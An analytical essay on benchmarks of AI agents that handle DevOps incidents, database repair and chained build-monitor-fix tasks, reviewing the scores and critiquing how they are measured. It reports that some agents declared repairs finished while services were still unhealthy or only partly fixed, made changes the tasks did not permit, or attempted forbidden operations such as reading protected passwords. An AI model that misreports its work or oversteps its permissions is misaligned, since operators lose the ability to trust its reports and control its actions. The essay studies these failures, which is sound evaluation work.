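None of this means that Claude Code was guessing. Its score simply doesn't show that it could tell one kind of problem from another.

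The lowest scores are also odd, because they are worse than guessing would usually produce. DeepSeek-V3.1 in OpenHands and Claude 4 Sonnet in Aider solved no monitoring tasks, but an agent guessing among the five labels would get every task wrong only about once in 2,000 attempts at the full set. The grader also fails a run that leaves no answer file, so these agents may often have failed to submit a valid answer. If so, their zeros are weak evidence of whether they can recognise a memory leak.

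While building FDE-Bench, Ding and colleagues found that a simple baseline program could solve their pilot tasks. It copied the task description into configuration files without reading the application's code. This worked because the early descriptions repeated 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for. The team discarded those results and rewrote the descriptions. It now rejects any task that can be solved by this program, by a minimal placeholder server or by doing nothing.

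### From 70% in Python to 24% in Java and Go

OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 70.4% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 23.87% of the Java and Go issues in DevOps-Gym. Tang and colleagues offer several explanations: models see more Python in training, Java and Go programs have to compile and often have complex dependencies, and models may have memorised parts of SWE-bench. The DevOps-Gym issues may also be harder for reasons unrelated to language. The study cannot separate the effects of these factors because they all differ between the two benchmarks. Doing so would require at least a set of new Python issues collected in the same way as the Java and Go ones.

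Tang and colleagues tried to keep memorised code out of DevOps-Gym by testing 20 snippets from each candidate project. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each snippet and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a snippet as risky if the two matched closely, and report excluding projects in which at least 20% of snippets were risky. Caddy reached 27% with Claude Sonnet 4 but still appears in the release task described above, perhaps because experts wrote that task themselves. The filter makes the 23.87% more credible, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised the 70.4%.

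Newer results give a rough idea of the size of that effect. Mercor tested models on the public SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 50 new tasks of the same kind. Claude Opus 5 fell from 93.5% to 82.0%, Claude Fable 5 from 95.9% to 78.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 88.5% to 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash barely changed (82.9% to 82.7%), though its score should also have fallen if the new tasks were simply harder. Memorisation could explain this pattern, but with only 50 new tasks, each new score has a margin of roughly 11 points either way. The largest drop, 25 points, is much smaller than the 46.5-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and DevOps-Gym.

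Programming language may account for some of the rest. On APEX-SWE's log-based tasks, which all used the same harness and grading, the eleven models averaged 27.3% in Python, 20.4% in Go, 20.0% in C++, 12.1% in TypeScript and 10.0% in Java. In relative terms, the drop from Python to Java is almost as large as the one Tang and colleagues found. But there were only ten Java tasks, all on one publishing platform, so the project may matter more than the language.

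Compilation is a weak explanation for these differences. Kottamasu and colleagues suggest that Go's compiler helps agents by giving them early feedback, while TypeScript's strict type checking hinders them. But both reject faulty code before it runs, so the same property would have to help in one language and hurt in the other.

Current models also do very well outside Python. Claude Opus 5 scores 96.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 298 issues in nine languages including Java and Go. This is slightly higher than its score on SWE-bench Verified. Models may have memorised some of these public tasks too, but the result makes it unlikely that Java and Go are still a major barrier in themselves.

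Human reviewers removed issues whose tests were unfair from SWE-bench Verified, but Tang and colleagues describe no similar review of the issue-fixing tasks in DevOps-Gym. Some patches counted as failures in DevOps-Gym may therefore be correct but rejected by an overly specific test. The drop suggests that in 2025 a high score on well-known Python projects was a poor guide to performance on other projects, but it doesn't show that agents were 46 points worse at Java and Go.

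### Tests that must match an unseen fix

Claude Code fixed 74 of DevOps-Gym's 310 issues but wrote acceptable tests for only 43 of the same 310. When writing tests, the agent sees the faulty code and a description of the bug, but not the developers' fix. The tests are acceptable if at least one fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code, and none fails on the fixed code.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the need to work out how the program behaves when it runs. The grading probably also contributes. Suppose a function crashes on an empty list. One reasonable fix returns zero, and another reports a clear error. If the agent's test expects zero but the developers chose the error, the test fails on the fixed code, even though it would have caught the original crash. The score therefore depends partly on whether the agent predicts a design decision that the bug report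 may not mention.

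## Failures in diagnosing and repairing live incidents

In a live incident, an agent starts from symptoms rather than the bug description it gets when fixing an issue in DevOps-Gym, and the service keeps failing while it investigates. Clark and colleagues ran four agent-model pairs on SREGym's 90 problems. Each pair attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. Each cell in the table gives the figure without noise first, then the figure with noise.

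| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

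The models tested scored between 38.1% and 72.6% on diagnosis and between 40.4% and 78.5% on mitigation. They were current in spring 2026, so newer models would probably score higher.

Noise lowered the diagnosis score of every pair of agent and model. Clark and colleagues conclude that mitigation is more robust to noise than diagnosis, because an agent can notice that a repair has not worked and try again. Mitigation was more robust for three pairs, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points on mitigation and only 10 on diagnosis. It often ran out of time in the noisy system.

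### A fall on new kinds of failure

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and another 43 resemble them but use different applications or components. The other 13 cover faults and failure modes that only SREGym has, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. The next table shows how often each pair got both the diagnosis and the mitigation right.

| Agent and model | 34 older problems, no noise | 34 older problems, noise | 13 new problems, no noise | 13 new problems, noise |
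|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 52.0% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 45.1% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 51.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

Without noise, the three stronger pairs scored 33 to 46 points lower on the new problems than on the older ones. Claude Code's score fell because it correctly diagnosed only 38.5% of the new failures, compared with 74.5% of the older ones. It mitigated 74.4% of the new failures, a slightly higher share than for the older ones.

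Oddly, Claude Code did much better on the new problems when there was noise. Thirteen problems with three attempts each make 39 runs, so the rise from 28.2% to 48.7% means 19 successes instead of 11. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.282 \times 0.718}{39} + \frac{0.487 \times 0.513}{39}} \approx 0.108.$$

The 95% margin is therefore about ±21 points, roughly the size of the rise. With four pairs in the table, one jump that large could easily be chance.

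The small sample also makes the size of Claude Code's drop uncertain. With noise, it scored almost as well on the new problems as on the older ones. Combining the runs with and without noise gives 56% on the older problems and 38% on the new ones, a gap of 18 points instead of 33. Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did far worse on the new problems in both conditions, so the new problems are probably harder, but the results don't show how much harder for the best agent.

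### Stopping at the first plausible cause

Clark and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found that agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of a web shop lacks a setting that it needs to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another service and raised it, which left the fault in place. Claude Code blamed the software that collects traces.

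Agents didn't always reach the right diagnosis even when they saw the right evidence. In another problem, a service keeps crashing because someone has changed the password of the database it depends on. Agents saw that the service could reach the database over the network but could not log in, which points to the password. In one run, the agent several times listed the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still blamed a shortage of memory.

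The disk problem was harder. A disk intermittently fails to read files, and the databases that use it crash with an "input/output error". In nine runs by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 (two "yes" answers out of nine), and none identified the type of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested reading the operating system's log or the disk's own health data, which Clark and colleagues call standard responses to hardware failures.

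These checks might not have helped, though. If the benchmark only imitates a failing disk, as one passage in the paper indicates, the disk's health data would show nothing wrong. The agents still made a mistake by not considering the hardware at all.

In the overload problems, agents usually found the bad application setting, which shows up in traces and configuration files, but they never identified how it interacts with the limit on processor time or memory. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

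One overload comes from a setting that makes every service clear unused memory far too often. An agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and the profile service, although the profile service needed only microseconds per request. It concluded that a rule in netem, a tool designed to imitate slow networks, was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, and the agent never checked the memory setting or restarted the services. It may have blamed netem because it was guessing how a test author would break the system.

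### Diagnosis without a language-model agent

Several of SREGym's developers have since built a diagnosis pipeline that has no language-model agent. Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, describe how it works:

1. An ordinary program reads the cluster's configuration, events, recent logs and resource use, and summarises the signs of failure for each component.
2. Jev, a model that answers questions only by choosing from a list of options, picks the component most likely to be the source.
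3. The program collects more detail about that component and numbers each piece of evidence.
4. Jev decides whether the component is the origin, a victim or unrelated, and chooses the evidence that best supports its answer.
5. The program writes the report, or moves on to another component if the evidence is too weak.

In one problem, a web server keeps running out of memory. Its configuration allows 256 mebibytes, but each new pod gets only 16 because a webhook (a program that Kubernetes calls when it creates a pod) rewrites the limit. The cluster has four other webhook configurations. The collecting program found the mismatch and worked out which webhook applied to this pod, so Jev only had to pick the right component and the right piece of evidence.

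The pipeline attempted 21 SREGym faults five times each and passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%). It took a median of 14.6 seconds, and Jev's calls cost about 15 cents in total. For every fault, either all five attempts passed or all five failed, so the repeats add little information. The pass rate of 16 out of 21 faults has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%. The score is not directly comparable with Claude Code's 72.6% because the faults and the grading model were different.

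The result suggests that for many of these faults, the main skill is comparing what is running with what the configuration specifies. The program does this for every component, so it would not skip the front end as the agents did. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the program did much of the diagnosis.

But the program makes no repairs. Its developers also help to develop SREGym, so they may have built it to look for the kinds of mismatch that the benchmark contains. A better test would use faults that someone else wrote after the program was finished. If the program did well on that test, a high diagnosis score on similar faults would be weak evidence that an agent can reason about an unfamiliar failure.

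### From the diagnosis to the repair

As the section on grading explained, agents tested on SREGym restored service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. Without noise, between 16% (Codex) and 32% (Stratus with Kimi K2.5) of each agent-model pair's successful mitigations came from runs with a wrong diagnosis. One likely reason is that the same few actions fix many different faults. Claude Code and Codex changed the system most often by restarting a deployment, which accounted for 29% to 40% of their changes.

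Engineers who read the agent's report will notice if it misunderstood the failure, even though customers may not, because a wrong diagnosis can lead the engineers to change the wrong part of the system, and the fault can then return.

Agents also failed to mitigate the failure in 11% to 32% of the runs in which they had diagnosed it correctly. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies mitigation separately. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique. A model reads the evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes an action and its target. The evaluator compares the proposal with a list of valid plans for that incident.

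Five language models that could look up related material named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But when a model got both the service and the type of fault right, its proposed action was still invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. For example, a model might identify a fault in DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses, then propose restarting the service, which does not repair the address lookup.

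The DNS faults account for much of this gap. They make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and no model produced a valid plan for any of them. The best model, GLM, produced valid plans for 60.3% of all incidents, or about 88% of those without a DNS fault. A valid DNS plan must also name the dependency to repair, and Qi and colleagues found that the plans often omitted it. Some of the failures may therefore be incomplete answers that an engineer could easily finish, rather than wrong ideas about the repair.

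When the diagnosis was correct, none of the five models Qi and colleagues tested was clearly better than a simple rule at choosing what to do. The rule had one standard action for each type of fault, such as restarting a failed pod. Given the correct diagnosis, it produced valid plans in 59.9% of cases. GLM's plans were valid in 60.5% of the cases it had diagnosed correctly, and the other four models did worse.

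To check the validity labels, the team ran one model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans on the valid list restored the service. But the team counted a recovery only if the plan was already on that list, so the published result doesn't show whether any plans labeled invalid would also have worked.

R2Act's models had one attempt at a plan, while SREGym's agents could try a repair, see that the service was still failing and try another. This may be why SREGym's agents failed less often after a correct diagnosis, although the two benchmarks also test different faults.

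### How repairs fail in Incident-Arena

Fu and colleagues ran ten models on Incident-Arena's 20 tasks three times at each available reasoning level, for 3,000 runs in total. In the abstract, they report a pass rate of 64.3% for the best configuration. In the conclusion, they report 65% and identify the configuration as GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning level. A chart of results by task shows that this configuration passed 36 of 60 runs, or 60%. Across all reasoning levels, Astra passed 59% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 43% to 74%.

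Astra did best overall but failed all 15 of its runs on one task, in which sending chat messages becomes slow and then the message store slows down too. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 13 of 15 runs on that task.

Fu and colleagues classify the failed runs in two ways. The first counts every problem that occurred in a run, so one run can appear in several rows. The second gives each run a single class, based on the first rule it matches in a fixed order. The figures marked "about" come from adding up the percentages for each model.

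| Problem | Failed runs in which it occurred | Failed runs assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 | 317 (16%) |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 | about 427 (22%) |
| The planted fault or its damage remained | 809 | 170 (9%) |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | about 517 (27%) |
| The service was still unhealthy when the agent declared success | 756 | 466 (24%) |
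| Other | not given | about 51 (3%) |

The single-class column adds up to 1,948 failures, while the paper's pass counts imply 1,861, so small differences between rows mean little. The choice of column matters more. A leftover fault or its damage occurred in 42% of failed runs, but only 9% are assigned to that class because most of these runs matched an earlier rule. Anyone using only the single-class column to decide what to improve would underestimate this problem.

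In 302 of those 809 runs, a planted fault was still in place. In the other 507, the damage caused by the fault remained. In the chat application, for instance, an agent can correct the settings of the component that orders messages but leave the duplicate or inconsistent records that the component has already produced.

Partial repairs were common in the 12 tasks with more than one planted fault. Agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. As in SREGym's overload problems, agents found one cause and did not look for a second.

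The models also failed in different ways. Like Astra, GPT-6 Sol often ran out of time or steps before declaring that it had finished (27% of its failed runs). Unpermitted changes were the main cause of about 30% of the failed runs by GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.7.

### Complete fixes that do not pass

Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes and the remaining correct actions almost immediately afterwards. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record of actions, 1,638 (55%) included every action in the reference solution, which Fu and colleagues call a full fix. Yet only 966 of these (59%) passed.

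The other 672 runs failed despite the full fix. In 340 of them, the repair passed the safety checks but the service was not healthy during the three-minute grading period. Sometimes a queue was still emptying or a restart was still in progress. More often, the earlier fault had left a backlog or bad records that the agent needed to clear. Most of these services did not recover during grading, so waiting a little longer would often not have been enough.

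Another 329 runs failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these as agents undoing their own success. In 38 runs, the agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far. In 145, it moved a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. These 145 runs may not be undone repairs. The record shows whether an agent took each action in the reference solution, not whether the result was correct, so some of these agents may have chosen an unsafe time from the start.

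Fu and colleagues then looked at what agents did after their last correct action.

| Behaviour after the full fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Made fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63.4% |
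| Made 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 65.6% |
| Made 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52.3% |

Agents that stopped sooner passed more often, which seems to contradict the idea that they stop too early. The pattern also appears within 11 of the 12 tasks that have enough runs to compare, so differences in task difficulty don't explain it. But taking longer to stop may be a result of trouble rather than its cause, because an agent has a reason to stop when it sees a healthy service and keeps working when it sees errors.

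Fu and colleagues recommend checking the repair under load and then leaving it alone. The advice is sensible, but the table doesn't show that more checking leads to more success. To test this, researchers could randomly assign half the runs to a harness that rejects an agent's declaration that the incident is resolved until the service has stayed healthy for several minutes.

They also conclude that agents are "mainly bottlenecked on knowing when to stop", but the counts support a weaker claim. In about 65% of the failed runs with a usable record, the agent never applied the full fix. In only 18%, it applied the full fix but the service had not yet recovered. The conclusion fits better if it also covers agents that declare a partial repair complete, since they too wrongly believe that the incident is over.

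### What more reasoning buys

Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Eight of the ten models in Incident-Arena offered the same five levels, and each level had 480 runs.

| Reasoning level | Pass rate | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

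The pass rate was 4.6 percentage points higher at the highest level than at the lowest, and the cost was 2.3 times as high. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rate runs from -4.8 to +13.8 points, so the true effect could be zero. The highest level gave the best result for only three of the eight models.

If the gain is real, each additional repaired incident costs

$$\frac{\$3.38 - \$1.46}{0.438 - 0.392} \approx \$42.$$

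That costs much more than an average run but much less than most serious outages, so a company might reasonably pay for the highest level, although the evidence that it helps is weak.

The average may understate the benefit on complicated incidents. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on the 12 tasks with several faults but fell by 3.1 points on the eight tasks with a single fault. The one-hour limit may also reduce the gain, since longer reasoning uses part of that hour. Even so, the small overall improvement suggests that more reasoning before each action does little to correct a wrong belief that the service has recovered.

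### Comparison with human database administrators

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares agents with people at database repair. Its 106 scenarios run on live PostgreSQL databases with active users and stored data. Six general models and two specialised database agents that used GPT-5.5 each attempted every scenario once.

Across the 848 automated runs, 32.7% had a correct diagnosis, 19.6% restored the database or removed the fault, and 12.4% did so while meeting the safety constraints. The best automated system repaired 17.9% of the scenarios safely, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. The human result shows that impossible tasks cannot explain the low automated scores.

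The gap between agents and humans on DBA-Bench is far wider than scores on SREGym or Incident-Arena suggest, but neither of those reports a human score. The faults also differ, since DBA-Bench can require an agent to trace a cause through thousands of measurements and choose between several repairs with different drawbacks. Newer models have come out since the July 2026 test, so the gap may have narrowed.

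A later benchmark gives some idea of current performance. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGDBENCH*, tested agents on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. The best, a simple agent with GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and the next-best model in the same harness scored 44.92. These are not pass rates. The repair counts for 70% of the score and the written diagnosis for 30%. If the user's queries take $r$ times as long after the repair as they did before the fault, the repair score is

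$$R = 80 - 10(r - 1) \quad \text{for } 1 \leq r < 8.$$

An agent still earns 70 points for a repair that leaves the database twice as slow as normal. It can score more than 80 by making queries faster than before, and it scores zero if queries fail or take at least eight times as long. The researchers chose test cases on which an agent using the older model o3 had done badly, so the scores probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary database faults.

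Incomplete recovery was the most common failure for the best agent, as it was for many of the agents in Incident-Arena. In 56.2% of its error cases, the queries ran correctly but took more than 20% longer than normal. In one case, background programs kept sending large updates that slowed the database. The agent ended their connections, then did so again when the programs reconnected. This took four of its ten steps, and it didn't find where the updates came from. A human administrator who reviewed the run said the agent should have traced the updates to their source and limited them there. Ending active connections could also have interrupted someone's work.

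Being able to try a repair and see its effect still seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues also ran two specialised systems, D-Bot and DBAIOps, on GPT-6 Astra. These systems write a diagnostic report without testing any repair, and a separate model call then turned the report into a repair script. Both scored about 20, whereas the same model scored 56 when it could run commands on the database and respond to the results.

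## Chained stages, continuous operation and repeated runs

Most of the results so far come from tasks that start with a freshly prepared system, involve one piece of work and are graded once at the end. Production work is continuous, so a mistake in the build affects every later stage, a second incident can begin before the first is over, and an agent may have to repair the same database twice in one week.

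### Four stages in a row

Tang and colleagues built 14 tasks that each take one project through all four stages of DevOps-Gym. The agent starts by repairing a build that the researchers broke, for example by removing a dependency. It then runs the program and looks for a performance or resource problem of unknown type. Next, it changes the code to fix the problem. Finally, it rebuilds the program and writes a test that would catch the problem if it came back. The agent solves the task only if it passes every stage.

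Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini each attempted the 14 tasks, and neither solved one. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot carry context from stage to stage or plan across stages. But zero is also the most likely result for an agent that loses nothing between stages. Multiplying Claude Code's scores on the separate stages gives

$$0.5185 \times 0.2056 \times 0.2387 \times 0.1387 \approx 0.0035,$$

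or 0.35% per task. That is 0.05 expected passes in 14 tasks, and the chance of even one pass is under 5%. At these rates, it would take about 850 chained tasks without a single pass to show, with 95% confidence, that chaining itself makes agents worse.

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that a stage is as hard in the chain as on its own. The detailed results give a rough check on the second assumption.

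| Stage | Claude Code, separate tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet, chained | GPT-5-mini, chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 51.85% | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Monitoring | 20.56% | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Issue fixing | 23.87% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Test writing | 13.87% | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Sonnet did about as well at each stage of the chain as on the separate tasks, or better. Multiplying its success rates at the chained stages still gives only a 0.7% chance of passing every stage of a task, or 0.1 expected passes across all the tasks.

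The results table also shows seven of the 28 runs passing a later stage after failing an earlier one, although according to the paper a failure at any point ends the pipeline. Sonnet misidentified a processor problem in the storage server MinIO, then passed both the fixing and test-writing stages. On two memory leaks, Sonnet failed the build but passed monitoring, so some working version of the program was presumably running.

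Tang and colleagues attribute the successful fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis to coincidence, since different performance problems can look alike in the code. All three of Sonnet's successful fixes followed wrong diagnoses, and none of its five correct diagnoses led to one. This could be chance with such small counts, but it is no evidence that later stages depended on earlier ones. GPT-5-mini came closest to passing every stage. On a memory leak in Spring PetClinic, a demonstration web application, it passed the first three stages and failed only to write an acceptable test.

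A better experiment would run each chain twice, once with the agent's own earlier work and once with a correct result supplied at the start of every stage. The difference would measure what agents lose by carrying their own context and mistakes forward. The experiment would also need stages that agents usually pass. If agents passed each stage 80% of the time and the stages were independent, they would be expected to complete 41% of chains, or almost six of 14 tasks, so a result of zero would be strong evidence of a problem.

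### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon tests whether an agent can keep a service running as new faults arrive. A program injects about sixty faults into a running application over 60 minutes, at a rate that rises fourfold, and then injects none for another 30 minutes. The faults include the faulty code and configuration changes described earlier. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whatever the agent has done. At the peak, 10 or 11 faults are active at once.

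The scheduler starts the agent every two minutes, and each time the agent has 110 seconds to read the alerts, investigate and act. Grouping the alerts is hard because the faults overlap. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could belong to more than one active fault.

After the run, a program computes the score from the recorded evidence. For each injected fault $f$, it awards up to three marks:

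- $a_f = 1$ if the agent reported an incident that contains an alert from this fault and that the program matches to it (correlation).
- $b_f = 1$ if the agent named exactly the right service and the setting, code or other artifact responsible (localisation).
- $c_f = 1$ if the agent's action restored the service before the benchmark removed the fault (repair).

If the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any time, such as reading protected passwords, $d = 1$; otherwise $d = 0$. With $n$ injected faults and a credit of $m_f$ for each, the score is

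$$\frac{100}{n}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)\sum_f m_f, \qquad \text{where } m_f = \tfrac{1}{3}\,a_f\,\bigl[1 + b_f(1 + c_f)\bigr].$$

Suppose a run has three faults.

| Fault | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong database port | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Faulty price check | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Memory limit too low | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The score is $100 \times (1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 0)/3 = 55.6$ if the agent attempts no forbidden operation. One attempt halves the score to 27.8, even if the benchmark blocks it, and further attempts don't lower the score any more.

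The agent repaired the memory fault but gets no credit for it, because the formula counts a stage only if the agent has passed all the earlier ones. An agent that correctly grouped the alerts for every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3.

### A rulebook without a model

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model. They ran each of those nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows a selection. Degradation measures how many user requests failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, relative to a run in which nobody intervened.

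| Method and model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Degradation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
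| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

The runbook is a short program that looks up each alert in a fixed table. It rolls a service back after an alert about errors or slow responses, adds copies of the service when too few are available, and responds to most other alerts with a restart. Only Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored higher than the runbook.

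Keep-agent also relies on rules. It groups alerts with Keep, an open-source alert manager, and calls a model once every two minutes for the diagnoses and a repair plan. RAG uses the same prompt and retrieves telemetry the same way, but leaves the grouping to the model. RAG scored 18 points lower than Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 and 23 points lower with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rules were much better than either model at sorting alerts into incidents.

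No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most methods that acted chose a service with an active fault but applied a remedy that didn't work. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted faults it never repaired.

Some repairs also failed because agents acted too late. In one run, a deployment pointed to the wrong version of a program (a bad image tag), and the correct response was a rollback. Claude Code identified the right service but tried two configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It rolled back the deployment two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. In another application, Keep-agent responded to the same type of fault with a rollback about three minutes after the fault began, and the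 service recovered.

As faults accumulated, agents wrote more reports but took few additional actions. ReAct's reports rose from about four each time it ran to more than 35, while no method averaged more than 5.3 attempted changes per call in any ten-minute period.

Four methods with Kimi K2.5 left users between 24% and 51% worse off than no intervention, but this measure is noisy. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built for the benchmark, never changed the system, so its degradation should have matched the no-intervention level of 100%, but it measured 92.8%. OpsMem, one of the four harmful methods, made only five changes in three runs and still reached 124%. Each application has only one recording without intervention for comparison, so chance differences between runs may explain much of this. RAG's 150% is more likely to include real harm, because it made 68 changes and almost half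 of them touched no active fault.

### Low-cost models and short repair windows

Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models because real teams handle many alerts, and kept the budget under $8 a run. Neither model was the most capable available, so the results don't show how well a frontier model would do.

The repair windows are also very short. Faults last 4 to 12 minutes and then disappear, whereas a fault in production stays until someone removes it. Among the methods that used Kimi K2.5 and grouped alerts well, the median time to detect a fault was 146 to 189 seconds, so a four-minute fault would often disappear before the agent could act on it. Correcting source code takes longer still, because the agent has to write a patch, build a new image and deploy it. For methods that made any successful repairs, the median repair time ranged from about 7 to 13 minutes, so the shortest faults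 were almost impossible to repair in time.

Sixty faults an hour is far above a normal incident rate, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules.

| Faults per run | Correlated | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

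The same agent repaired half of the faults in short runs that had only five. But those runs also kept every fault active until the end and used different schedules, so having fewer faults may not be the main reason for the difference.

These runs also show a weakness in the score, which drops by only a third while the repair rate drops from 50% to under 1%. In the five-fault runs, the agent repaired 15 of 30 faults but earned repair credit for just five, because it hadn't correctly identified the cause of the other ten. A diagnosis that gives the right cause in different words also gets no credit for localisation. The repair rate is therefore more useful than the overall score to a company that mainly wants its service restored.

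The rankings depend on very few runs. Each combination of method and model had one main run per application, all with the same fault schedule. On Astronomy Shop, a demonstration application, ReAct scored 20.1 with the shared schedule but 7.3 and 17.0 with two others, one of them on a different cluster. Using the same schedule for every method makes the comparison fairer, but another schedule could produce a different order. The gap between ORBIT's 25.6 and ReAct's 25.4 is too small to rank one above the other.

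### One success, any success, every success

Repeated runs of the same task can answer three different questions. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent passes task $i$ in one run, and let there be $N$ tasks. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k.$$

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single run passes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs passes, which is useful when someone can inspect several patches and keep the best. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ runs pass. It suits an agent that works unattended on a live system, where a failed run can do damage. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows the advice to run every task several times and report both pass@k and pass^k.

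The average alone does not determine how often an agent succeeds repeatedly. Take the 64.3% that Fu and colleagues report for their best configuration on Incident-Arena. Three different agents could have that average:

- If every task has a 64.3% chance of success, the agent passes three runs in a row $0.643^3 = 27\%$ of the time.
- If half of the tasks always pass and the others pass 28.6% of the time, the figure is $(1 + 0.286^3)/2 = 51\%$.
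- If 64.3% of the tasks always pass and the rest never do, it is 64.3%.

Measured results usually lie between these extremes. Across all reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs on Incident-Arena. Fu and colleagues put its chance of passing three runs in a row at 41%, and five in a row at 33%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been 21% and 7%, but it passed all 15 runs on three tasks and none on four others.

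Fu and colleagues slightly overestimate these chances, because they raise each observed pass rate to the third or fifth power. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use a formula that avoids this bias. If $c$ of $n$ runs passed, they calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ runs contains only passes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

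If Astra passed a task in eight of 15 runs, this gives a 12.3% chance of passing three in a row instead of 15.2%. Across all 20 tasks, it lowers Astra's figures to about 39% and 30%.

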